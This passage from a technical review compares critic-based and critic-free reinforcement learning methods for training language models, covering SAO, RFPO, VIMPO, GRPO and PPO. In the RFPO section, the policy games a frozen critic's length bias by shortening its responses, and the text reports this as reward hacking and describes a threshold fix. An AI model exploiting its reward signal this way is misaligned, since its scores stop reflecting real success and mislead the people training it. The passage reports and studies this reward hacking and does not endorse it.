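Without pretraining, SAO finished behind GRPO on single-turn reasoning and slightly ahead with tools. Bai and colleagues conclude that a critic adds little when a solution has one final reward and no tool use, but helps divide credit among an agent's turns. Their other results fit this explanation less well. Li²SAO's final lead over GRPO was larger without tools (3.4 points) than with them (2.8 points), so a critic with a better start may also help with single-turn reasoning. SAO without pretraining also fell behind on single-turn problems after its critic's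 explained variance had become positive, so the untrained critic may not fully explain the gap.

The training times weaken the argument that critics use too many resources. Both critic methods trained a second network, which took extra memory, but they finished sooner than GRPO because they didn't wait for groups of responses to finish.

The gains were smaller on software engineering. Bai and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter models for 200 updates and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified. SAO without pretraining beat GRPO by 0.8 and 0.4 points, or four and two tasks out of 500. Li²SAO beat GRPO by 2.6 and 1.4 points, and GSPO, another critic-free method, by 1.4 and 0.6 points. Methods with critics therefore scored higher in both teams' agent experiments, but the margins are small enough that repeated runs could change the order.

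### Using the critic as the reward

A critic that predicts success could also replace the answer check. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlocking the Critic* with Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO). They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, using about 560,000 checked attempts. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's score as its only reward. "Reward-free" describes only this second stage, because the critic had already learned from real outcomes.

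The raw score quickly failed as a reward. Among attempts at the same problem with the same result, the critic gave lower scores to longer ones. The policy learned to exploit this by writing shorter responses, and their length fell 73% within 100 updates. Li and colleagues then corrected the score for length and converted it to a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. This reward matched the answer check on 93.4% of the 512 attempts used to set the threshold.

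With the length correction but no threshold, the policy reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO with answer checks. It later lost this gain as its response lengths drifted. With the threshold, the policy did not reach that peak, but training stayed stable for more than 300 updates because raising a score that already passed brought no extra reward. These results confirm the earlier warning that a critic is no longer protected against reward hacking once its output becomes the reward.

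After 300 updates, RFPO averaged 41.1% on four tests and PPO averaged 41.8%. Both started from 40.0%, so PPO's gain of only 1.8 points was easy to match. Stronger evidence comes from training with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half of RFPO's attempts before they reached a final answer. Under that limit, RFPO averaged 47.6% in regular tests during training and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO averaged 46.6% and used 327. PPO with a 5,120-token limit averaged 48.3% but used 388 GPU-hours.

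Li and colleagues also measured how well the critic predicted success from partial attempts, by checking how often it ranked an attempt that eventually succeeded above one that failed. Random guessing gives 50%. After 256 tokens, the critic was right about 96% of the time across all problems, mainly because it could distinguish hard problems from easy ones. For attempts at the same problem, it was right about 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096, so it could tell good attempts from bad ones only after a substantial amount of reasoning.

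That delay limits how early training can stop an attempt. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.7% of attempts finished, and only 21% of those the critic approved were correct. Training at that limit lowered accuracy in regular tests from 49.1% to 39.1%.

Li and colleagues also attribute PPO's instability to making several updates from each batch, rather than to the critic. Their early runs failed with several updates per batch and became stable with one. Their runs used $\lambda = 1$, so they don't test the settings that failed at ByteDance.

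### Deriving values from the policy

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, try to get token-level credit without training a critic. Their method starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For the best possible policy $\pi^*$ under this penalty, they show that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

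The right side is the token's advantage. The left side contains only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give to possible next tokens. $\mathrm{KL}(s_t)$ is the average of the log-ratio over the tokens the policy might choose, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A token therefore has a high advantage if the best policy makes it unusually likely compared with the reference model.

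VIMPO trains the policy so that the sum of the left side over a rollout matches the final reward minus the group average. In the running example, the sum should be +0.30 for the rollout that ends at 47 and −0.70 for the one that stops at 53. A PPO-style update also uses the left side as each token's advantage.

The formula resembles PRIME's token rewards, but PRIME trains a separate scorer. The equation holds only for the best policy, which training has not yet found. Until then, many sets of token scores can add up to the right total, so matching the total doesn't ensure that the false sum of 53 gets a low score.

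On four mathematics tests, VIMPO averaged 39.5% and GRPO 37.4%. When Kang and colleagues randomly reversed a quarter of the rewards, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2% after 200 updates. They ran each experiment once, with a 4-billion-parameter model, and did not compare VIMPO with PPO or VAPO. VIMPO uses eight attempts per problem to estimate the starting value, so it doesn't solve the problem that led Z.ai to adopt a critic.

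### What is known about closed laboratories

Published training methods vary in whether they use a critic. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 among systems trained without one, and ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking among efforts to repair critics. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use a critic. All these developers published reports on their training, so these examples are weak evidence about companies that keep their methods private.

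Neither OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT's critic, nor Sutskever's 2025 prediction about value functions, nor the experiments above show whether closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a critic to train their current reasoning models. The strength of those models is not evidence either way, since training has produced strong reasoning both with and without a critic.
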